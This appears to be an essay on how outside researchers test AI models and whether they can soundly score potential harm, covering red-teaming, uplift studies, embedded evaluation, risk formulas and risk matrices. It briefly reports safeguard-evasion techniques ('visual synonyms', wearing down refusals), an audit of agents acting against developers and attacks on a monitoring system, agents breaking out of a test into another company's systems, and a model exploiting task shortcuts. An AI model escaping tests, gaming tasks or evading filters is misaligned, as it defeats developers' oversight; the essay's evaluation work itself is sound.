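# The Role of External Researchers in Rating the Potential Harms of AI Models

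## How outside researchers come to test AI models for developers

Before releasing a new AI model, its developer often asks external evaluators from universities, non-profits, consulting firms and government institutes to test it. These evaluators mostly report what the model did. Sometimes the developer also wants to know how much harm the model could do, but it is much less obvious that outsiders should answer that question.

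Suppose a developer gives a university biology group two weeks with an unreleased model and asks it to list the laboratory tasks the model can help with, then score from one to ten how much damage the model could do in the wrong hands. Making the list is ordinary scientific work, but the score depends on who would misuse the model, what they could have found without it, and what would stop them. The group will learn none of this by testing the model.

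In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI describes inviting a panel of specialists to try biological scenarios of their own design on two models, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The specialists used a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, including harmful ones. They scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice materially closer to doing the work competently, and it included their answers in its overall assessment before deploying both models.

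### Why developers ask outsiders

Developers bring in outside researchers partly for knowledge they lack themselves. A biosecurity specialist may notice a danger in a laboratory procedure that an AI researcher would miss, and a professional penetration tester can judge whether a model's hacking skills would work on a real target. Both examples come from *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on the practices of its member companies. Some of the relevant knowledge is classified, so government institutes can fill a role that universities cannot.

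Outsiders also catch things that insiders have stopped looking for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives an example from DALL-E, the company's image generator. Outside testers found they could get sexually explicit pictures past its defences with "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the forbidden image. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system.

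Another reason to bring in outside researchers is public trust. A developer cannot publish everything relevant to a model's safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluation as a way around this, in which evaluators see the private material and tell the public what they conclude. But the developer usually picks the evaluator, so it is unclear how much trust this should earn.

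Legal duty has so far been developers' weakest motive for using outside evaluators. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law required outside evaluation in September 2026, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended it for large developers. Political pressure has had more effect than the law. That month, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

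### The forms the work takes

Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its faults. A red-teamer might rephrase a forbidden request until the model complies, or wear down its refusals over a long conversation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly uses experts to test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the experts either work through the set steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. This goes deeper than automated tests, but it takes a lot of labour, and the experts usually try each scenario only once.

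Capability tests measure what a model can do. The simplest are sets of questions, with a second language model marking the answers against a scheme that experts have written. Longer tests give the model a task with many steps, such as finding a "flag" that the testers have hidden in a computer system. Human uplift studies take the most work. In these studies, researchers compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Only uplift studies directly measure marginal uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what existing tools allow, but even they use harmless stand-in tasks.

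An evaluator can also check the developer's reasoning instead of its model. Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests advanced models, reviewed the part of one report about AI systems automating research and development (METR, 2026). For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

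Reviews of this kind suit work that outsiders could not easily repeat. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to see the worst case. Few groups outside the big companies have the equipment to do that. So OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods over several weeks, adopted some of their suggestions, and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

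An audit of company practices looks at who monitors a developer's models, which uses the monitoring covers, and what staff do when something goes wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot audit at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. In a narrower exercise, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses.

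The newest form is embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to internal systems, documents and staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators, unlike others, can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it, and talk to employees. The argument for embedding is largely that it allows earlier testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, while some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, when the company is already using the model internally. This criticism of late testing seems right, but whether embedding fixes the problem depends on the contract, and contracts differ a great deal.

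### From contract to system card

SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risk, has tested several OpenAI models before release. Its test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 was fairly typical, and other evaluators have described the steps that come before and after such a test.

The work starts with a contract. OpenAI's outside assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company offers all of them compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI states that no payment depends on the result. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published, evaluators keep the right to use their work for research and academic publication, but need the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI calls these excerpts illustrative, so SecureBio's terms may differ.

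Dave Kasten of the non-profit Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a test. UK AISI copes by doing as much as it can before the model arrives. Its staff write and approve the tests and draft the report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make.

From 2 to 9 April, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 (saved versions of a model still in development). OpenAI had switched off the filter that normally blocks biological content, so the testers could see what the model itself would produce. They ran question sets and longer agent tasks and compared the results with those of other leading models. GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on the question sets. It also did well on the agent tasks, though SecureBio found those results less conclusive.

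In some engagements, experts also question the model themselves. Specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* records their view that the model gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. SecureBio tested the model's biological safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of users.

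Outside evaluators usually complain that they get too little time. SecureBio agreed to five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, but received four, and it cut the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

Evaluators send a draft of their results to the company. OpenAI checks the draft for confidential material and factual errors, and approves it for publication. It also considers the results alongside its own tests when deciding on the model's release. A summary then appears in the system card, the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, and the evaluator may publish a fuller report on its own website. The fuller report is usually the one worth reading, because system cards can give little detail about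 how the evaluators reached their results. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the industry group behind AEF-1, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now".

### Work that nobody invited

Once the public can use a model, researchers can also test it without asking the developer. They choose their own questions and publish when they like, but they can start only after release, normally see the model only with its safeguards on, and must follow the company's terms of use unless it has promised not to sue them or close their accounts. The same organisation may do both kinds of work. METR tests unreleased models by invitation, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of models already on public sale.

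Developers often pay the researchers they invite, but not always. METR takes no fees from AI companies, though it gets some free use of their models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit Transluce, describes an arrangement in which OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment and Transluce accepts no payment. Even unpaid researchers depend on the developer for access to the unreleased model, and the developer can decline to offer it next time.

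### From 2022 to the autumn of 2026

OpenAI made preliminary risk assessments of GPT-3 and Codex, and brought in outside red-teamers for DALL-E 2 in 2022. It began to support independent evaluations of early checkpoints with GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) distinguished three sources of evidence: the developer's own tests, research by outsiders with access to the model, and external audits meant to help judge whether deployment is safe. The paper described the supply of auditors as under-developed.

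Governments became involved in November 2023, when the British institute started building its testing team. By mid-2025, pre-release testing had become routine for at least some models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a firm called Pattern Labs as testers it worked with. It also reported that outside testers had received early checkpoints and final candidates of its o3 model. METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025.

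AI developers began opening up to outside researchers faster in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent observers work inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access, and AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that within a week Anthropic had chosen Accenture, a consulting firm. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that by mid-October six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and access close to that of its own risk assessment teams.

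OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's part involves six people over four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Several safety researchers told reporters for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised.

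### Four things a developer may ask for

More access does not determine what the evaluator should report. A developer may ask for any of four things, and can easily mix them in a single request.

A *test finding* reports what a model did under stated conditions, with no claim about how much harm follows. GPT-5.5's scores on SecureBio's question sets are test findings. Producing such findings still takes some judgement. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how METR estimated the length of task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by how long the task would take a human. The estimate fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut. Disagreements over such judgements concern the measurement, though, and evaluators can check the records of what the model did.

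The other three are harm judgements, because each is about damage in the world. A *harm score* is a number or grade for how much damage a model, or one of its outputs, could cause. The university group's mark out of ten is an example. OpenAI's panel did not quite produce harm scores, since its members graded the help the model gave and left the company to work out what damage might follow. Any harm score needs a scale, and somebody has to decide what each grade on it means.

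A *risk estimate* gives how likely a harm is and how large it would be in a described setting. For example, the biology group might estimate a one in a thousand chance each year that someone will use the model, with its filters on, to start an outbreak that kills a hundred people. No capability test yields that number by itself. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that no biological evaluation, including uplift studies, directly measures biological risk. To turn a test finding into a risk estimate, the evaluator has to add assumptions about attackers, obstacles and defences.

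An *acceptability judgement* is a verdict on whether a risk is low enough to train, use or release the model. Two people can agree on the estimated risk and still disagree on whether it is acceptable, because one thinks the benefits of release justify a one in a thousand chance of harm and the other does not. An outsider who gives such a verdict comes close to certifying the model. After its first year of tests, UK AISI wrote that the science was too young for independent evaluators to certify that any system is safe.

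## What a harm score measures

Suppose the university biology group finds that the unreleased model gives sound advice on 40 out of 50 laboratory tasks. To score the model's potential damage out of ten, the group still has to judge who might misuse the advice, how often they would try, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each success would do. It also needs to know which safeguards the developer will have in place when it releases the model.

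In risk analysis, a *threat model* describes who would do what with an AI model. The choice of threat model matters because the same advice might greatly help a student working alone but be useless to a government laboratory whose staff already know it.

### The formula

Once it has a threat model, the group can calculate a score:

expected extra harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success

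"Expected" means the average over many years under the same conditions, so the harm in any one year could be quite different. The part in brackets measures marginal uplift. A score calculated this way is a risk estimate in one number, because it combines the chance of harm with its size.

In this invented example, criminals make 200 attempts a year to break into hospital payment systems, and 1% of them succeed, each doing $10 million of damage. With the model's help, 1.5% succeed, so the model adds one successful attack and $10 million of damage a year. The table shows what happens when the surroundings change but the model stays the same.

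| Invented case | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with the model | Expected extra harm a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 200 | 1% | 1.5% | $10 million |
| Criminals have worse tools to begin with | 200 | 0.1% | 1.5% | $28 million |
| Fewer attempts | 20 | 1% | 1.5% | $1 million |

The largest score is 28 times the smallest, even though a laboratory that tested only the model would get the same result in all three cases.

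The formula assumes that the model changes only the success rate. A model could also lead more people to try, or help them pick richer victims. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a fuller version that allows for this. For each route of attack, they multiply attempts, success rate and damage with AI, and subtract the same product without AI. They then add up the results for all routes. If the model in the starting case also raised attempts from 200 to 300, total damage would rise from $20 million to $45 million, an extra harm of $25 million. Putting 300 attempts into the short formula gives only $15 million, because it leaves out the damage that the 100 new attempts would do even at the old success rate.

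This looks like more than a theoretical worry. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. All four factors contributed to the increase in risk from AI, in proportions that varied by attack, and no single factor accounted for most of it.

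Most serious attacks have several steps, and the attacker has to get through all of them, so both teams estimate the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the chances of the steps. If an attack has five steps and each works 40% of the time, the whole attack works about 1% of the time. A model that raises one step to 60% raises the whole attack to about 1.5%, and a model that makes that step certain to work raises it to only about 2.6%. But if the other four steps nearly always worked and this one rarely did, making it certain would take the attack from very unlikely to nearly certain. The significance of a perfect result on one laboratory task therefore depends on how likely the untested steps are to work.

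Anterola and colleagues account for safeguards with another multiplier, which they set to 1 for an AI model that anyone can use through the developer's public service. The multiplier is lower when the developer restricts access, and it can be higher when anyone can download the model, since users can then remove its protections. With hypothetical multipliers of 0.2 for a model limited to approved customers and 3 for a downloadable one, the $10 million in the starting case becomes $2 million or $30 million. They rate their evidence on release conditions as the weakest part of their harm model. This weakness matters because a developer deciding on a release has more control over this factor than any other.

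A single figure for expected harm also doesn't show whether the harm comes from frequent smaller losses or rare large ones. A $10 million theft every year and a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster both have an expected loss of $10 million a year, but most people would want to know which they were facing.

### What to compare the model with

Neither testing a model alone nor having experts grade its answers can show how often people would succeed at a harmful task without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google asking specialists whether its Gemini models had answered 50 adversarial questions accurately. The exercise measured accuracy, but not how much more harm somebody could do with the answers. Red-teaming has a similar gap, since it often stops once the model produces something harmful.

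Uplift studies are meant to fill this gap. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, to show whether the people using it contributed anything or just passed on its output. Researchers also need evidence that results on harmless stand-in tasks carry over to the dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that performance on a stand-in should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks before researchers extend the findings to less similar ones. This threshold is low and leaves a lot of room for error when the real task is building a weapon.

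One proposal is to report uplift as a ratio, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it. A ratio is easy to understand and works for any kind of task, but it is a poor guide to harm. An increase in the success rate from 1% to 1.5% gives a ratio of 1.5, and so does an increase from 10% to 15%. If there are 200 attempts a year and each success causes $10 million in damage, the first increase adds $10 million in damage a year and the second adds $100 million.

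The ratio also becomes infinite when people could not do the task at all without the model, because the calculation divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given somebody a new ability, and say it deserves the closest scrutiny. That is a sensible use of it, but an infinite ratio doesn't show how large the increase is, since even a rise from zero to one in a million produces one. Subtraction works with a zero baseline, and in the invented example it would show that this rise adds about $2,000 a year.

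Small studies can also miss important effects. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to recruit enough people to detect the smallest uplift that matters for safety, and they use a fivefold increase as their example. A study just large enough to detect a fivefold increase could easily miss a rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.5%, which may matter if there are many attempts.

"Without the model" can mean several things. Murray and colleagues' cyber study uses a baseline in which attackers get little or no benefit from AI. A developer might prefer to compare its new model with those already on the market, because withholding the new one would not remove the others. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they measure different things. Suppose five models come out in succession, each raising the success rate by a tenth of a percentage point. In the invented example, every model scores $2 million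 against the one before it, though together they have added $10 million. A developer that always compares its model with the latest rival could keep reporting small increases, however large the total became.

### How well anyone can fill in the numbers

Cybercrime is the easiest area for this kind of calculation because it happens constantly and people count it, but the numbers are still rough. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion. These figures don't contradict each other because they cover different things, but an evaluator who thought AI would raise cybercrime by 5% would calculate $25 billion in added annual costs from the first and less than $1 billion from the second.

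Murray and colleagues had to ask people to estimate the effect of AI on each factor. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to supply 50 estimates, with reasons, for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for the chance that a step in an attack would succeed.

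When outside evaluators test a model, they learn most about success rates, which is where the experts differed least. There was more uncertainty about how many people would attack and what the attacks would cost, and further testing will not settle either question.

Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers could use all of the AI's capabilities, with no safeguards in place. They found extra risk from the best systems of the time in seven of the nine scenarios, but they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could see exactly where they disagreed. This seems a good reason to do the arithmetic even when nobody should trust the total. When two people both call a risk "significant", it is hard to tell whether they agree unless they also give numbers, because one might expect 50 attempts a year and the other 5,000.

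Anterola and colleagues structured the calculation the same way for biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number. So the biology group would be giving a mark out of ten in the field where a defensible score is hardest to produce.

### Whether harm belongs to the model

All this suggests a deeper objection to harm scores, which is that the thing they try to measure is not in the model at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make the best-known version of the argument. They are mainly concerned with people misusing models, and their reasoning goes roughly like this:

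1. Whether a model's output does harm depends on what somebody does with it and what defences stand in the way.
2. The model has no access to those facts, and a malicious user can keep them from it.
3. The same output can therefore be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.
4. So nobody can say how safe a model is until they have specified a setting.

Their clearest example is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a malicious web page. The email might mention a deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show the model. To refuse every such email, a model would have to refuse ordinary emails too.

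They make a similar point about disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They also argue that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts of a biological attack are getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it.

The phishing example still works, but the pathogen example is dated because it relies on a claim about what models contribute, which changes as they improve. The specialists who questioned GPT-5.6 Sol for SecureBio in 2026 thought it gave real help even to experts. Models that carry out most of an attack on their own also leave fewer steps for the outside world to obstruct. Neither change refutes the argument, since targets and defences still matter, but both make the model a larger part of the explanation for a harm.

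Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model that produces them is defective in any setting. They originally listed nonconsensual sexual images of adults as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether someone has consented.

In a reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) argues that it sometimes makes sense to put protections in the model and sometimes makes more sense to put them elsewhere. This claim about where to intervene is plausible, but one could accept it and still think that harm depends on context.

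A stronger reply is that some abilities are dangerous in almost every realistic setting. One example would be the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human help. The damage would vary with who had a model with this ability and what they attacked, but it is hard to think of a general release in which the damage would be small. Cyanide harms nobody while its bottle stays shut, but we still label it as poison because it is dangerous under nearly all the conditions we care about.

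I think this reply succeeds for labels and fails for numbers.

Evidence from the model can sometimes support a warning label, which covers a wide range of settings. But a figure such as $10 million a year applies to only one setting, and the invented example shows how much the figure changes when the setting changes.

Evidence from the model alone can support a low score more easily than a high one. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) agree that an evaluation has to consider both the context and the path from model to harm, but point out that a model which clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to manage the real one. If a model doesn't improve anyone's chance of success or encourage more or bigger attacks, it adds no harm, whatever the other numbers in the estimate are. Success on a simplified task isn't enough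 to justify a high score, because the harm still depends on the context and the path.

A workable compromise is to score a specific version of a model in a specific use. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of limit for outside verifiers' findings. The verifier would record the version, the permitted uses, the users, the connected tools and the safeguards. A new version would need a new review, and a finding about one group of customers would not automatically apply to another. They note that a company might use the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs independent checking.

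Scoring a model's harm for a named use works well for harms that arise in ordinary use but less well for misuse, because criminals do not keep to the permitted uses. For misuse, the "named use" has to describe who can get the model, which protections it comes with, and what those people are likely to try. That description soon goes out of date if anyone can download and alter the model.

### Grades and thresholds

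Because the numbers are so uncertain, many assessors use grades instead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer call a risk "moderate" or "critical", give separate grades for probability and impact, or state a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed scheme by other researchers, with ten levels of risk. It combines grades of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with grades of likelihood that each cover a stated range of odds.

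A threshold is a point on such a scale that triggers some action. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, set theirs at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds specify the size of a harm but not a numerical probability. Aviation rules specify both. For example, Murray and colleagues cite the American requirement that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

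Developers mostly define their thresholds in words, and these thresholds measure different things. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three companies. Google DeepMind's is based on damage, which it describes as "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's "High" threshold is based on what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and specifies no comparison. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold in the version of its policy that the study covered.

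Even a threshold that refers to uplift may not specify how much is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for setting its limit at "material uplift" without defining "material".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends a numerical threshold. This would be easier to check, but choosing the number takes a value judgement as well as evidence.

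### Multiplying and averaging grades

Grades rank things but don't measure how far apart they are. Grade 4 is worse than grade 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Problems arise when people treat the grades as ordinary numbers, as they often do in a *risk matrix*, a table that combines a grade for likelihood with a grade for severity.

Suppose an evaluator grades severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two grades. On this invented scale, severity 2 means $1 million to $10 million of damage and severity 5 means more than $1 billion. Likelihood 1 means less than a 1% chance each year, and likelihood 5 means more than 50%. A fraud with a 60% chance of doing $5 million of damage scores 2 × 5 = 10. A disaster with a 0.5% chance of doing $5 billion of damage scores 5 × 1 = 5. The fraud scores twice as high as the disaster, but its expected damage is much lower, at $3 million a year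 compared with $25 million.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, shows that such errors are a general feature of the method. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. When more severe risks are less frequent, it can do worse than choosing at random. This last result should worry anyone grading AI misuse, where catastrophes are much rarer than small frauds. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard misranks two fuel leaks.

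Averaging harm grades can also hide severe harm. If one model output could do $500,000 of damage and another $5 billion, an evaluator might grade them 1 and 5 and report an average of 3. If grade 3 covers damage between $10 million and $100 million, the reported average is far too low, because the average damage is about $2.5 billion, which belongs in grade 5. The same thing happens when a developer averages several raters' grades, which also hides their disagreement.

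Some scales avoid part of the problem. If each step on both scales is a tenfold increase, adding the grades is roughly the same as multiplying the underlying numbers. The total is still coarse, since two risks with the same total could differ almost a hundredfold, but trivial risks will usually score lower than enormous ones. Averages are still misleading on these scales.

Replacing grades with dollars is also only a partial answer. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of risk. It is probably safest to report likelihood and severity separately, each as a range, and to combine them only when real numbers support them. The biology group could then write that a serious outbreak seems very unlikely but could kill thousands, which is more useful than a score of six.

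### Whether one scale can cover every harm

So far, damage has been measured in dollars, which suits theft and ransomware. Murray and colleagues choose a unit to fit each kind of risk, and use dollars for cyberattacks. They do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as job market disruption.

Governments put deaths and dollars on one scale when they decide how much to spend on making roads safer. The American laws treat 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion as two separate ways to meet their threshold. They set no exchange rate between the two, although dividing one by the other would give $20 million per person. An evaluator who gives both harms a nine out of ten has chosen an exchange rate, usually without saying so.

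Privacy harm is harder to score because it varies from person to person. If a model reveals a home address, most people will suffer little, but someone hiding from a violent former partner could be killed. The average harm per leaked address would describe neither case well.

Discrimination fits the formula worst, because there may be no attacker and no attempt, just a company using a model to sort job applications. An evaluator could still count wrongful rejections. If a company handles 100,000 applications a year and the model raises the rate of wrongful rejections from 2% to 3%, it turns away 1,000 more people. But the count would be the same whether the model rejected those people at random or rejected 1,000 members of one ethnic group. Only the second case is discrimination, so the count doesn't measure what the evaluator wanted to measure. Ziosi and colleagues report that discrimination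 and harms to human rights are hard to estimate clearly, even when assessors use grades or descriptions instead of numbers.

Leaving out harms that are hard to count would give all the attention to those that are easiest to count. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) lists discrimination and toxic content alongside weapons and cyberattacks as potentially intolerable risks. It does not propose a standard severity scale for the whole list, and it recommends adding qualitative assessments to the numerical ones. This suggests that a report can cover different harms without measuring them all in the same unit. An evaluator can list expected deaths, financial losses and which people's rights a model would affect. Anyone who wants a single total then has to state how many dollars, or how many wrongful rejections, they would count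 as equal to a death.

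## Whether judging harm is part of a scientist's job

Nobody can find out by experiment how many dollars equal a death. One response is that researchers should stay out of such questions, and that the university biology group should hand over its test findings and let somebody else say how bad they are. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Science establishes facts.
2. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on values as well as facts.
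3. Researchers have no mandate to choose values for the public.
4. So researchers should report the evidence and leave verdicts to others.

The second premise is hard to dispute, because people who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree on whether the benefits justify it.

The third premise rests on an idea about democracy. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2013) argues for the "value-free ideal", the principle that moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding. His paper, *In defence of the value free ideal*, points out that governments rely on scientific findings. If scientists build their own moral views into those findings, a handful of experts end up setting goals that elected institutions should set.

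This is a good reason for researchers not to make decisions for the public, but a weaker reason for them to withhold their opinions. A doctor who advises against an operation makes a value judgement about pain and risk, but the patient still decides whether to have it.

For AI models, the "others" in the third premise are usually the developer, which is also unelected and earns money from the release. If the lack of a public mandate disqualifies the biology group, it disqualifies the developer too. The argument is therefore much stronger when a legislature or regulator has set the standard than when the developer has.

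Philosophers have argued mostly about the first premise.

### Why accepting a claim involves values

Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), thought the usual arguments that science involves value judgments were too weak. Those arguments are that scientists choose topics they care about and have biases like anyone else. But someone who believes science is value-free can answer that choosing a topic comes before the science starts, and that bias is a fault scientists should try to remove.

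Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but we don't need to be as sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

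Philosophers call this problem *inductive risk*, meaning the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, and the harm that each error would do. The chance of error never quite disappears because, as Heather Douglas (2009) explains in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, even very successful sciences leave a gap between the evidence and the theory.

The biology group faces inductive risk as soon as it makes a claim such as "this model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus". The claim could be wrong, because the group has tested the model only on harmless stand-in tasks. If the group wrongly makes the claim, the developer may hold back a useful model for no reason, and if it wrongly denies it, somebody may grow the virus.

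### How sure is sure enough

A short calculation shows how the costs of the two errors set the standard of proof. Suppose "dangerous" means that the model can guide a novice in this way, and the group thinks the probability of this is p. A false alarm means calling a harmless model dangerous, and a miss means calling a dangerous model harmless. The cost of each error is how much worse things turn out than they would have with the right call. Then:

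expected cost of saying "dangerous" = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

expected cost of saying "not dangerous" = p × cost of a miss

The group should say "dangerous" when that has the lower expected cost, which happens when p × cost of a miss is greater than (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm. Rearranging this gives a rule:

call the model dangerous when p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

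Suppose p is 5%. The table measures costs in units of one false alarm.

| | A miss costs 99 times a false alarm | A miss costs 9 times a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | 1 / (1 + 99) = 1% | 1 / (1 + 9) = 10% |
| Expected cost of saying "dangerous" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected cost of saying "not dangerous" | 4.95 | 0.45 |
| Better call | Dangerous | Not dangerous |

Two groups could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. A developer that hears only "not dangerous" cannot tell whether the group put the probability of harm at 5% or one in a million.

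The rule uses only the ratio between the harms of the two errors, so the group doesn't have to put a figure on either. But the rule minimises the average harm, and some people would rather guard against the worst case. A group that did so would ignore the probability that a model is dangerous and call it dangerous whenever a miss would be worse than a false alarm, which is probably true of every advanced model. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought this kind of reasoning too cautious as a general rule but sometimes right, and admitted that he couldn't say when. So the group has to make a value judgement about how cautious to be, as well as about the ratio.

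### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey thought scientists could avoid these judgements by not accepting or rejecting hypotheses. In his view, they should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. Applying the stricter standard to both doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough. If the scientist tells them both the probability that the batch is free of active virus, each can apply their own threshold.

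Findings about AI models also have different users, who may act differently on the same 5% probability. A developer that wants to let anyone download its model can't recall it after release, so it might consider a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm and decide not to release the model. A developer that offers the same model through a service it can switch off might use a ratio of nine and go ahead. Both can use the probability to decide, but a single verdict would be wrong for one of them.

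Jeffrey allowed one alternative, in which the scientist makes a separate decision for each use. An AI evaluator would then judge whether one planned release is acceptable. This would stop the developer from applying the judgement to a riskier release, but the evaluator would still have to assume how bad each mistake would be.

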